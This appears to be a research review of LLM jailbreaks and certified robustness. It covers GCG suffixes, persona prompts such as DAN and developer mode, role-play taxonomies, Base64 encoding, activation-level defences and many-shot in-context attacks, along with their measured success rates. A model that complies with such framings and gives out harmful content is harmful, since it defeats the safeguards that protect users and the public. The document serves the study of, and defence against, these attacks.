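# Long human-written jailbreak prompts and the limits of certified robustness

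## Jailbreaks, and what a robustness certificate promises

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. People began writing and trading jailbreaks as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly as long passages of readable prose. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer search could produce much shorter ones. Designers tested most of the defences that followed by running the attacks they knew about and counting how many failed. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack below a certain size, usually a small number of words, can succeed. Handwritten jailbreaks tend to be far larger, so it is not obvious that the proofs apply to them.

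### Tokens and refusals

A language model handles text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of web text, a good deal of it objectionable, and after this stage alone a model can produce harmful content, as Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Developers therefore add another training stage, often reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

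The result is an aligned model, meaning one trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. "Alignment" often covers much more, but *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in this narrow sense, as does most work on jailbreaks.

Refusal is a learned tendency that comes in degrees, and a jailbreak is anything that makes a model comply with harmful requests more often. When Zou and colleagues gave 388 harmful requests to the OpenAI models of the time with no attack attached, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%.

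### A short attack and a long one

Zou and colleagues became well known for an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix of 20 tokens. A program repeatedly substitutes tokens in the suffix, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The intuition is that a model that starts by agreeing will probably go on to comply. The finished string, called an optimised suffix, usually looks like gibberish to a person.

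The attack worked surprisingly well on the models of 2023, including models not used in the search. A single suffix, found using only small open models, got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47.4% of the test requests. Trying several suffixes on each request and counting any success raised that rate to 86.6%. By the same measure, the rate was 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

Many human-written jailbreaks, by contrast, assign the model a character to play or describe a fictional world where the usual rules no longer apply. Researchers sometimes call these prompts expertise-based, because their writers rely on their understanding of how models respond rather than on numerical optimisation. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets over the year to December 2023,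 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The people who write jailbreaks can have little expertise. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues infer that most of the writers were amateurs.

The average jailbreak in that collection is 555 tokens long. An early, widely copied family averages 426 tokens, and a later, more elaborate one averages 934. The forbidden questions used in *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a survey that compared many attack methods, average 14.78 tokens. Adding a GCG suffix to such a question a little more than doubles its length, while a 555-token prompt is nearly forty times as long as the question.

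### Measuring an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets the model to answer, as judged by a stated grader. Rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the graders match. Zou and colleagues count a success when the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task, and acknowledge that a person may have to decide. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) automatically checks replies against a list of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts any reply that contains none of them as a successful attack. Shen and colleagues are stricter and require the model to actually answer the question. Suppose someone asks how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the model only explains what a botnet is. The phrase list would count that reply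 as a successful attack, but the stricter rule would not.

A defence's empirical robustness is the share of harmful requests that the defended system still rejects under the attacks that people have tested.

A proof of robustness needs an exact threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. In the simplest case in Kumar and colleagues, the attacker may turn a harmful request $P$ into $P + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any sequence of at most $d$ tokens. Broader versions let the attacker insert the tokens within the request, either in one block or scattered. In others, the attacker may replace tokens, and the size of the change is the number of positions that differ.

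GCG with its 20-token suffix fits the simplest version once $d$ reaches 20, but many attacks do not. Zou and colleagues took the requests on which their suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and one of the researchers spent thirty seconds on each, rewording the readable part of the prompt by hand. Nearly all of them then succeeded. A reworded prompt is no longer $P$ plus a suffix, because $P$ itself has changed, so a proof about suffixes does not cover it.

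Certificates state their limits in tokens, but *LatentBreak* (2025) points out that existing jailbreak benchmarks do not account for how many tokens each attack uses, and so define no attack budget. Readers can see an attack's success rate, but often cannot tell from the benchmark whether a given certificate covers the attack.

### Tests and proofs

In a toy language of ten words, an attacker who can add up to two words to the end of one harmful request has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 possible inputs. If researchers have collected thirty endings that fooled earlier systems, and a new filter catches all thirty, its empirical robustness is 100%. But nobody has tested the other 81 inputs, and if just one gets through, the filter fails against any attacker who finds it, so a proof of robustness for this threat model has to cover all 111.

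In the toy language one could check every case, but with a real vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of length twenty, far too many to check. A proof has to argue from the way the defence is built. For example, a defence in the toy language could delete the last two words of every input and pass the rest to a filter that recognises the original request. Whichever of the 100 two-word endings the attacker adds, deletion restores the original request and the filter flags it, so there is no need to check each ending separately.

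But if an attacker adds only one word, the deletion also removes the last word of the request, possibly the one that made it harmful. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn of this with almost the same example in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. A guarantee for attacks of up to two tokens has to hold at every length up to two, so the figure to report is the smallest one over all suffix lengths.

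The gap between tests and proofs has had practical consequences. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so an early defence rejected text with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Kumar and colleagues note that newer attacks got past such filters by generating natural-looking text. Chen and colleagues measured how much a filter's apparent robustness depends on the attack used to test it. They placed a perplexity filter in front of the open model Llama-3-8B and attacked it with 50 harmful requests and an improved version of GCG. When the search ignored the filter, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. When it took the filter into account, 88.0% succeeded with the same number of steps, and 99.3% with a longer search.

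A defence can also appear more robust than it is because the test cannot attack it properly. Under the same improved search, three defences that randomly alter the input before processing it had measured robustness between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues caution that these figures may overstate robustness, because randomness hinders the search. In one of their examples, adding a short plain sentence after the request was enough to make one of the randomised detectors label it safe.

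A certificate removes the dependence on who is attacking. It is a proof that a defence gives the safe answer for every input in the threat model. In the work at issue the defence is generally a safety filter, a classifier that labels a text harmful or safe before or after the model answers. Let $g(x)$ be the score that the filter gives to a harmful request $x$, with 1 for certainly harmful and 0 for harmless, and let $\tau$ be the score at which it raises the alarm. Let $D(x, x')$ be the size of the change from $x$ to $x'$, counted in tokens according to the threat model. Following the definition in Chen and colleagues, the filter has a certificate at $x$ for attacks of size $d$ if

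$$\min_{x' :\, D(x,\,x') \le d} g(x') \;\ge\; \tau .$$

The certified radius is the largest $d$ for which someone can prove this. The true radius may be larger, since a failure to prove the inequality does not mean that an attack exists. For one threat model and one set of requests, the quantities line up as follows:

share certified ≤ share safe against every allowed attack ≤ share that survived the attacks tried.

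Stronger attacks lower the right-hand figure, and better proofs raise the left-hand one. A defender would like to know the middle figure but usually can't determine it.

The inequality in the definition includes the case of no attack, $x' = x$, so a filter that misses the plain request cannot have a certificate for it. A certificate also covers only the filter's label, not what the language model behind the filter would write.

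Certificates so far cover only modest changes to a prompt. Kumar and colleagues erase tokens from the prompt and run a filter on what remains. With Llama 2 as the filter, they certify 92% of their harmful prompts against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Chen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which averages the filter's output over many randomly altered copies of the input. They report an average certified radius of 6.41 token substitutions in their suffix setting for a filter built on Llama-3-8B. The average for a GPT-4o filter is 2.02 when the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the request.

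Researchers first developed proofs of this kind for image recognition, before chatbots existed. Zou and colleagues say that hardly anyone uses them in practice, because they are slow, make the system worse at its ordinary job, and usually cover only a narrowly defined attack. Their narrow coverage is the problem relevant to long human-written prompts.

### The requests behind the certificates

Both sets of results come from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built to test GCG. It contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours, which are written as instructions. The attacker succeeds on a string if the model reproduces it exactly, and on a behaviour if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. The themes range from profanity and threats to cybercrime and dangerous advice. The strings are between 3 and 44 tokens long, with a mean of 16.

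AdvBench requests contain no role, story or other disguise, and Chen and colleagues observe that all of them are short. A certificate computed on AdvBench therefore applies to a bare request of about a sentence and to prompts close to it. A 555-token jailbreak that contains the same request is very far from the bare request when distance is measured in tokens.

### The claim to be tested

Chen and colleagues take up this problem in a short note among the limitations of their work. Smoothing-based defences, they write, work by moving unusual inputs back towards the kind of text that a model ordinarily sees, and the accompanying guarantees depend on the attack being short. Expertise-based attacks are often natural and typically lengthy, so the guarantees are less effective against them. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

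1. Human-written jailbreaks read as natural text: a language model assigns them a high likelihood.
2. They are long.
3. The certified guarantee holds only when the adversarial addition is short.
4. Therefore the guarantee does little against human-written jailbreaks.

The first two premises, length and naturalness, matter for different reasons. Given the third premise, length puts these prompts outside the proof, because an addition of several hundred tokens exceeds a radius of six or twenty. Naturalness matters because of how the defence may work. If it pulls strange text back towards normal text, it has little to correct in a prompt that already reads normally, even if the prompt is short. Fluency doesn't affect the proof, which only counts tokens.

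Chen and colleagues cite their own tests of an in-context attack as evidence. In this jailbreak, the real request follows invented examples of an assistant complying. They also say that they do not certify against attacks that use very long prompts, or against attacks that insert or delete tokens.

The wording of the third premise differs between versions of the paper. In one, the guarantees are "effective only when the length of the adversarial suffix is limited", so a long jailbreak falls outside them altogether. In the other, they are "most effective when the adversarial suffix is short", so a guarantee could weaken with length without vanishing.

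## Role-play and other framings that people write

Chen and colleagues direct their objection at expertise-based attacks, which are jailbreaks that a person writes from an understanding of how models respond, without using a numerical search to choose the words. A prompt written by trial and error still counts, because a writer who reads a refusal, guesses what caused it and rewords the passage is using judgement. GCG, by contrast, is a numerical search that keeps whichever token improves a score.

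### Borderline cases

Many attacks mix human and machine work. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoDAN as a genetic algorithm that repeatedly improves human-written prompts. A genetic algorithm produces many variants of a text, keeps those that score best and varies them again. The program chooses the final wording, so an AutoDAN prompt is not expertise-based, however much of the human original survives in it. GPTFuzzer's prompts are not expertise-based either. *JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes GPTFuzzer as mutating human-written prompts into new ones.

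In PAIR, one language model writes a fluent prompt to attack another and revises it over several rounds. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that PAIR takes an average of 34 seconds and about three cents' worth of queries to find a jailbreak. People contribute to the attacking model's instructions, which contain sample responses and guidance on improving an attempt. But no person writes the prompt itself, so it is not an expertise-based jailbreak, although a reader could easily mistake it for one.

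Attacks that use software to combine known techniques are harder to classify. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) built combination attacks from several simple techniques, including Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols. They chose the techniques themselves, guided by a theory of why models fail, and the software only assembled the result. These attacks are therefore expertise-based, but they would not be if a program had tried every combination and kept the highest scorer. Another of their attacks is borderline because GPT-4 picks out the sensitive phrases in a request so that the attack can disguise them. A person still designed that attack, so it is also expertise-based, but only barely.

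A multi-turn conversation is expertise-based if a person writes the messages to lead the model towards something it would refuse if asked plainly. The jailbreak is then the whole conversation, because the last message may not work on its own. Some conversations go wrong without anyone trying to make them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that models drift out of their usual character in long exchanges about a user's emotional troubles or about AI self-awareness. These exchanges fall outside the definition even if the model gives a harmful answer, because nobody in them is applying knowledge of how to get past a refusal.

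A certificate doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so any conclusion about whether certificates cover long human-written prompts should also apply to machine-written prompts of the same size and style.

### What the writers ask for

The most familiar kind of jailbreak gives the model a persona. The writer describes a character who answers everything, tells the model to be that character, and asks it the question. The best-known persona is DAN, short for "do anything now". In the simplest versions, the writer tells ChatGPT that it is DAN and keeps repeating that DAN need not follow the rules. Other writers set up two characters, one who answers normally and one who always gives the opposite answer.

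Feng and colleagues split a public collection of jailbreaks into sentences and sorted them by function. In the prompts that use character role-play, 208 of 530 sentences describe the character, and most of those portray someone free of ethical constraints and responsibility. Another 83 set out tasks or rules. Only eight show sample dialogue, the main component of an in-context attack.

Jailbreaks of this kind are usually templates with a slot that can hold any request, and the request usually appears word for word. In threat-model terms, the attacker inserts several hundred tokens around an intact $P$. Encoding or translating the request, by contrast, changes $P$ itself.

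Fictional framings put the request inside a story or an imaginary world. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a prompt in which a villain explains his plan to a captured hero, and the request becomes part of his speech. Fictional framings overlap heavily with persona framings, since a character usually comes with a setting.

Other writers claim an authority or a special mode, such as by saying that the model is now in "developer mode" or that the conversation is an exception to the usual ethical rules. The idea comes from computing, where a user with administrator rights can do things that others cannot. In a chat, the claim grants no rights because it is just more text for the model to read.

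Persuasion leaves the question recognisable and adds a reason to answer it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of a user saying that a request is for research or for educational purposes. Liu and colleagues have no separate class for persuasion, and their nearest pattern is the "research experiment", in which the writer stages a mock experiment instead of arguing for an answer.

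### Two attempts at a taxonomy

Liu and colleagues took their prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website billed as the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet. They reviewed users' posts from 11 February to 27 April 2023 and kept the 78 prompts designed to get past ChatGPT's safety mechanisms. Three researchers then classified the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing technical report. They compared results, merged and added categories, classified all the prompts again and agreed on ten patterns.

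They group the patterns into three types. In pretending, the writer changes the setting of the conversation but still openly wants an answer to the question. In attention shifting, the writer also changes the task, for instance from answering a question to continuing a paragraph. In privilege escalation, the writer tries to get the restrictions lifted. Pretending appears in 97.44% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 17.96% and attention shifting in 6.41%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a prompt can belong to several types.

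Liu and colleagues report the patterns in numbers of attempts. They tried each prompt 25 times per topic, so division gives the number of prompts:

| Type | Pattern | Prompts (of 78) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character role-play | 70 |
| Pretending | Assumed responsibility | 62 |
| Pretending | Research experiment | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | 3 |
| Attention shifting | Logical reasoning | 2 |
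| Attention shifting | Program execution | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Translation | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model | 10 |
| Privilege escalation | Sudo mode | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Simulated jailbreaking | 2 |

The 78 prompts have 156 labels in total, an average of two each. Only two of the prompts involve no pretending. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that anyone can invent a scene, while a translation attack requires knowing two languages and "sudo mode" requires knowing what the term means in computing.

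Shen and colleagues sorted their 1,405 jailbreaks by wording. They measured the similarity of each pair using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and linked pairs above a similarity threshold. An algorithm then divided the network into 131 clusters of near-copies, which they call "communities". About 91% of the clusters contain fewer than nine prompts.

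The researchers read the 11 largest clusters and named each for what its prompts had in common. "Basic" contains the original DAN and its close variants, which 39 accounts posted over 276 days. "Advanced" adds developer mode, instructions to ignore earlier instructions, and claims that the model's knowledge is out of date. Forty accounts posted prompts in this cluster. "Virtualization" prompts set the whole attack in a fictional world, "Narrative" prompts require answers in the form of a story, and "Exception" prompts include a claim that the usual ethical rules do not apply.

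Liu and colleagues count how often writers use a technique, while Shen and colleagues' clusters show which texts people copied and adapted. A technique that many people use in their own words could therefore be very common in the corpus without forming a large cluster. The two sets of prompts probably overlap, because Shen and colleagues took 79 of theirs from Jailbreak Chat.

Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users' own labels. They took prompts tagged "jailbreak" or "bypass", or posted in places devoted to jailbreaking. To check these labels, three people labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). But they judged only what kind of prompt each one was, so the corpus may include prompts that never worked. Both corpora end in 2023, so they show what people wrote for early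 versions of ChatGPT and may not reflect current habits. Still, role-play is so dominant in the smaller corpus that it is reasonable to treat a long persona prompt as typical of that period.

### How jailbreaks spread

Most accounts post a single jailbreak, but Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most prolific, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

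A new jailbreak typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. Shen and colleagues first saw a "Basic" prompt on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared elsewhere about a month later. Prompts in a cluster the researchers call "Anarchy" took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The posters had asked others not to share them publicly, to avoid detection. From September 2023 the websites became the main source, contributing more than three quarters of new jailbreaks in the following months.

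This process involves some selection. People discuss in the comments whether a prompt works, and Shen and colleagues think that users pass on the effective ones and write variants of them. The larger clusters lasted 208 days on average and reached seven sources, compared with 42 days and two sources for the small ones. "Basic" stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because developers had kept patching against it. The users are in effect carrying out a slow search, but people still write the variants, so the results remain expertise-based.

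### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

A chat model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but they compete when someone writes a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing text to which it assigns very low probability.

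Wei and colleagues demonstrate prefix injection, in which the writer asks the model to begin its reply with a given cheerful, agreeable sentence. The model complies because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a sentence, so the model's training in text prediction pushes it to continue with an answer. GCG exploits the same tendency.

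The researchers tested the explanation on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and judged the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests with the agreeable opening and 6% when the opening was replaced with "Hello!". A second technique, refusal suppression, forbids the phrases models usually use to refuse. With it, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests, but it answered none when the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers. The inverted rules have the same form as the originals and are about as long, so added length alone does not explain the effect. The result for the agreeable opening is weak evidence on its own, because with only 32 requests the difference is seven answers against two.

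The DAN prompt combines both pressures. Its detailed description of the character gives the model many instructions to follow. The writer also asks the model to start each reply with DAN's name, and a standard refusal is unlikely after that opening.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve this problem. They point to the training objective of InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier instruction-following model, which they treat as the basis for GPT-4. That objective penalizes the model for moving too far from the original text predictor and rewards it for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Developers were therefore balancing safety against text prediction even during the stage meant to make the model safe.

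### Mismatched generalisation

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has a skill that its safety training did not cover. Developers train a model to predict text using a far larger and more varied dataset than the one they use to teach it to refuse. The model may therefore understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

Base64 is the clearest example. GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests when they were in plain English, 6% when only the reply had to be in Base64, 9% when only the request was, and 34% when both were. GPT-3.5 could not follow Base64 instructions at all, and 91% of its replies in the version with both encoded were too unclear to classify. The weakness therefore appeared only once a model was capable enough to read the code.

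Wei and colleagues argue that a safety filter less capable than the model it protects may miss requests that the model understands, and that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model. This concern also applies to certified filters, which provide no certificate for a request they miss.

Role-play fits less neatly into either category. Wei and colleagues explain the popular role-play prompts mainly by competing objectives. Yet every role-play attack they tried failed completely on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. If specific training can stop these attacks, part of the problem may have been that earlier safety training did not cover role-play. The fix had a drawback, because Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play framing. It was also narrow, since at least one of the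 other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, since they could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and says that why safeguards fail is insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* studies mismatched generalisation using compound attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

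### What a persona changes inside the model

Open models allow a more direct test, because researchers can read and change their internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, using five different instructions per character and the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per character. Another model checked whether the replies were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the replies that passed to get a vector for each character.

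The researchers then looked for the direction in which these vectors varied most. In all three models it ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to roles like evaluator and consultant, and the model's normal assistant character was close to the consultant end. The characters lined up in much the same way in each model, with correlations above 0.92. To measure this directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

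$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the characters it fully played. The projection of an activation $h$ onto $v$ measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The researchers tried 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. Adding the persona raised the rate of harmful replies from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%. When they pushed the activations towards the assistant end of the axis, harmful replies became much less common. The models mostly gave harmless answers to the question rather than refusing outright. Pushing the other way made the jailbreaks slightly more successful. Because only the activations changed, these results are good evidence that the position on the axis helps cause the harmful replies.

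The result led to a defence that Lu and colleagues call activation capping. With $v$ scaled to length one and $\tau$ the lowest permitted projection, they replace each activation at the chosen layers by

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big).$$

If the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ is at least $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise it to $\tau$. With the best settings on Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The formula does not depend on prompt length, which is attractive given the limits of certificates. However, the 60% reduction was measured on one set of jailbreaks and is not backed by a proof.

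A character's distance from the assistant only partly explains how often the model gives harmful replies. In another experiment, the model played one of the 275 characters while answering an innocent question, and then received a harmful question. The further it had moved from the assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful reply, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful replies more often when it played the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

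They also found a similar axis in models before any assistant training. Pushing those models along it made them describe themselves as helpful human types, such as therapists and consultants. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from ordinary text, and later training moves it towards one of them but only weakly keeps it there. A persona prompt then makes the model imitate another of those characters. This account is compatible with both of Wei and colleagues' failure modes. The model may be following the instruction to play a part at the expense of safety, or it may never have learned to refuse while playing that part.

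Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. Spreading an attack over many turns may therefore help more because it lets the user send messages that would seem strange at the start than because of any momentum the conversation builds up.

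One limitation is that Lu and colleagues placed their persona jailbreaks in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation begins. Users of ordinary chat services usually cannot edit it, so Wei and colleagues excluded it from their threat model.

System prompts affect safety even when they contain no attack. Park and colleagues kept each jailbreak fixed and changed only the system prompt, using short descriptions of five ordinary personality traits. They tested seven open models against three automated attacks. In 18 of the 21 pairings, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default prompt did. In the most extreme case, success against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under every personality.

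No trait was consistently dangerous. The description of a conscientious person produced that 56-point rise under one attack and had no effect under another. Park and colleagues used Llama-2-13B's activations just before its reply to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC fell to 0.89 on prompts of a different style, ordinary roles that users had shared online. They make no causal claim, and some of what the predictor learned may be specific to one style of prompt.

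Later training can also change a model's resistance. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six methods to train open models further on harmless material, including school mathematics problems, then attacked them with DAN, a role-play prompt and three other jailbreaks. After a little training, the models were about equally vulnerable whichever method was used. With more training, the attacks succeeded increasingly often against models given standard supervised training, while some of the other methods largely prevented this increase.

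## In-context attacks

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. For example, if a prompt pairs several English words with their French translations, the model will usually translate the next English word.

An in-context attack uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to get around its safety training. The attacker places invented exchanges before the real request, showing a character who answers everything, whereas a persona prompt only describes such a character. The model would then have to break the pattern to refuse the request.

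### A handful of examples

Wei, Wang and Wang, who did not write *Jailbroken*, proposed the In-Context Attack (ICA) in October 2023. Ten invented examples raised the success rate against Vicuna, an open chat model, from 1% to 87%, according to the summary in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026).

Wei, Wang and Wang also offered a theoretical argument for why so few examples can matter. In simplified form, it assumes that a model has learned two ways of answering, one harmful ($H$) and one safe ($S$), and that the prompt shifts the weight between them. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on $H$ before any examples, which safety training has made very small. Suppose each invented example is $r$ times as likely in harmful text as in safe text. By Bayes' rule, the odds after $n$ examples are

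$$\frac{P(H \mid n \text{ examples})}{P(S \mid n \text{ examples})} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, r^{\,n}.$$

The odds grow exponentially, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is one in a million and $r$ is 10, six examples make the two behaviours about equally likely. Making $\lambda$ a thousand times smaller adds only three more. The argument requires that safety training leaves some weight on $H$ and that every example counts as new evidence. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) also takes the view that examples change which behaviour a model infers without changing its parameters, and extends it to prompts containing images.

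Wei, Wang and Wang also proposed the reverse, In-Context Defense (ICD), in which the defender places examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions before the user's message. They reported that this made jailbreaks less successful. In the equation, each refusal shifts weight back towards $S$, so only a few refusals should do little against a very long attack.

### Hundreds of examples

Very long attacks became possible in 2023, when the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) used the longer windows to scale the attack up to hundreds of examples. A language model without safety training wrote the examples, though people could have written them by hand. No search optimised the wording, so the attack still counts as expertise-based.

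In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) refined the attack to use only a few examples, chosen by random search. They report success rates above 80% against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but acknowledge that the plain version may be inefficient.

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's 2023 model. They used harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and innocent questions preceded by examples of insulting replies. The attack had no effect with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On the harmful requests, the success rate had not levelled off at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

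Some of the team then repeated the work with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of jailbreaks. Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher success rate against Claude 2.0 than any other technique in the benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

Claude was evidently harder to jailbreak than Vicuna. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a plain-language summary of the research, reports that a handful of invented dialogues still leads to a refusal. The standard attack also needs API access, because ordinary chat sites do not let users insert invented turns into the conversation history.

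### The power law

Success rates reveal little when an attack almost never works. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigns to particular harmful replies. They report the negative logarithm of that probability, which falls as the reply becomes more likely. With $n$ examples in the prompt, its average follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K .$$

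Here $C$ sets the curve's starting height, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the examples take effect, and $K$ is a floor that the curve approaches. If $K$ is zero, each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the left-hand side by $2^{-\alpha}$, and the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful reply with no examples, although in the formula it corresponds to one example.

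This illustration uses invented numbers to calculate from the law how many examples an attack needs. Suppose an attack starts to work when the left-hand side falls to 1, which for a single reply means a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. With $K = 0$, solving $C\,n^{-\alpha} = 1$ gives $n = C^{1/\alpha}$. The token counts assume 125 tokens per example, roughly the ratio in a projection from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025).

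| Invented case | $C$ | $\alpha$ | Examples needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 0.4 | 181 | about 23,000 |
| Higher intercept | 16 | 0.4 | 1,024 | 128,000 |
| Flatter slope | 8 | 0.2 | 32,768 | about 4.1 million |

Doubling $C$ makes the attack almost six times as long, but it still works on a model with a 128,000-token context window. Halving $\alpha$ makes the attack 181 times as long. If $\alpha$ fell to zero, or $K$ stayed above 1, no number of examples would be enough. At 125 tokens each, even ten examples come to 1,250 tokens, more than twice the average length of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected.

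Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia or logic questions. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging that useful ability. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

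The measured power law has a long, slow tail that the simple two-behaviour equation does not produce. In that equation, the negative log-probability falls linearly as examples accumulate, then settles exponentially fast once $H$ dominates. The Bayesian argument explains why examples push a model towards compliance, but it poorly predicts how many examples an attacker needs.

### Moving the intercept and the slope

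A defence that only raises the intercept forces the attacker to use a longer prompt. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during a model's standard safety training, with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and found that the intercept rose while the exponent stayed about the same.

They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, and tested the supervised version with up to 30. Again the intercept rose, the slope barely changed, and $K$ did not shift significantly. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave the same pattern. The researchers accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a short context window. But they found that adding a competing-objectives technique from *Jailbroken* to each example made harmful replies more likely at every length tested, which undoes some of that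 protection. Adding a GCG suffix gave mixed results, perhaps because the suffix's effect depends on its position in the prompt.

Changing the speaker labels had a similar effect on the curve. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the intercept moved substantially but the slope did not. The changed labels seemed to make the attack more effective, so a defender who blocks the standard labels may gain little.

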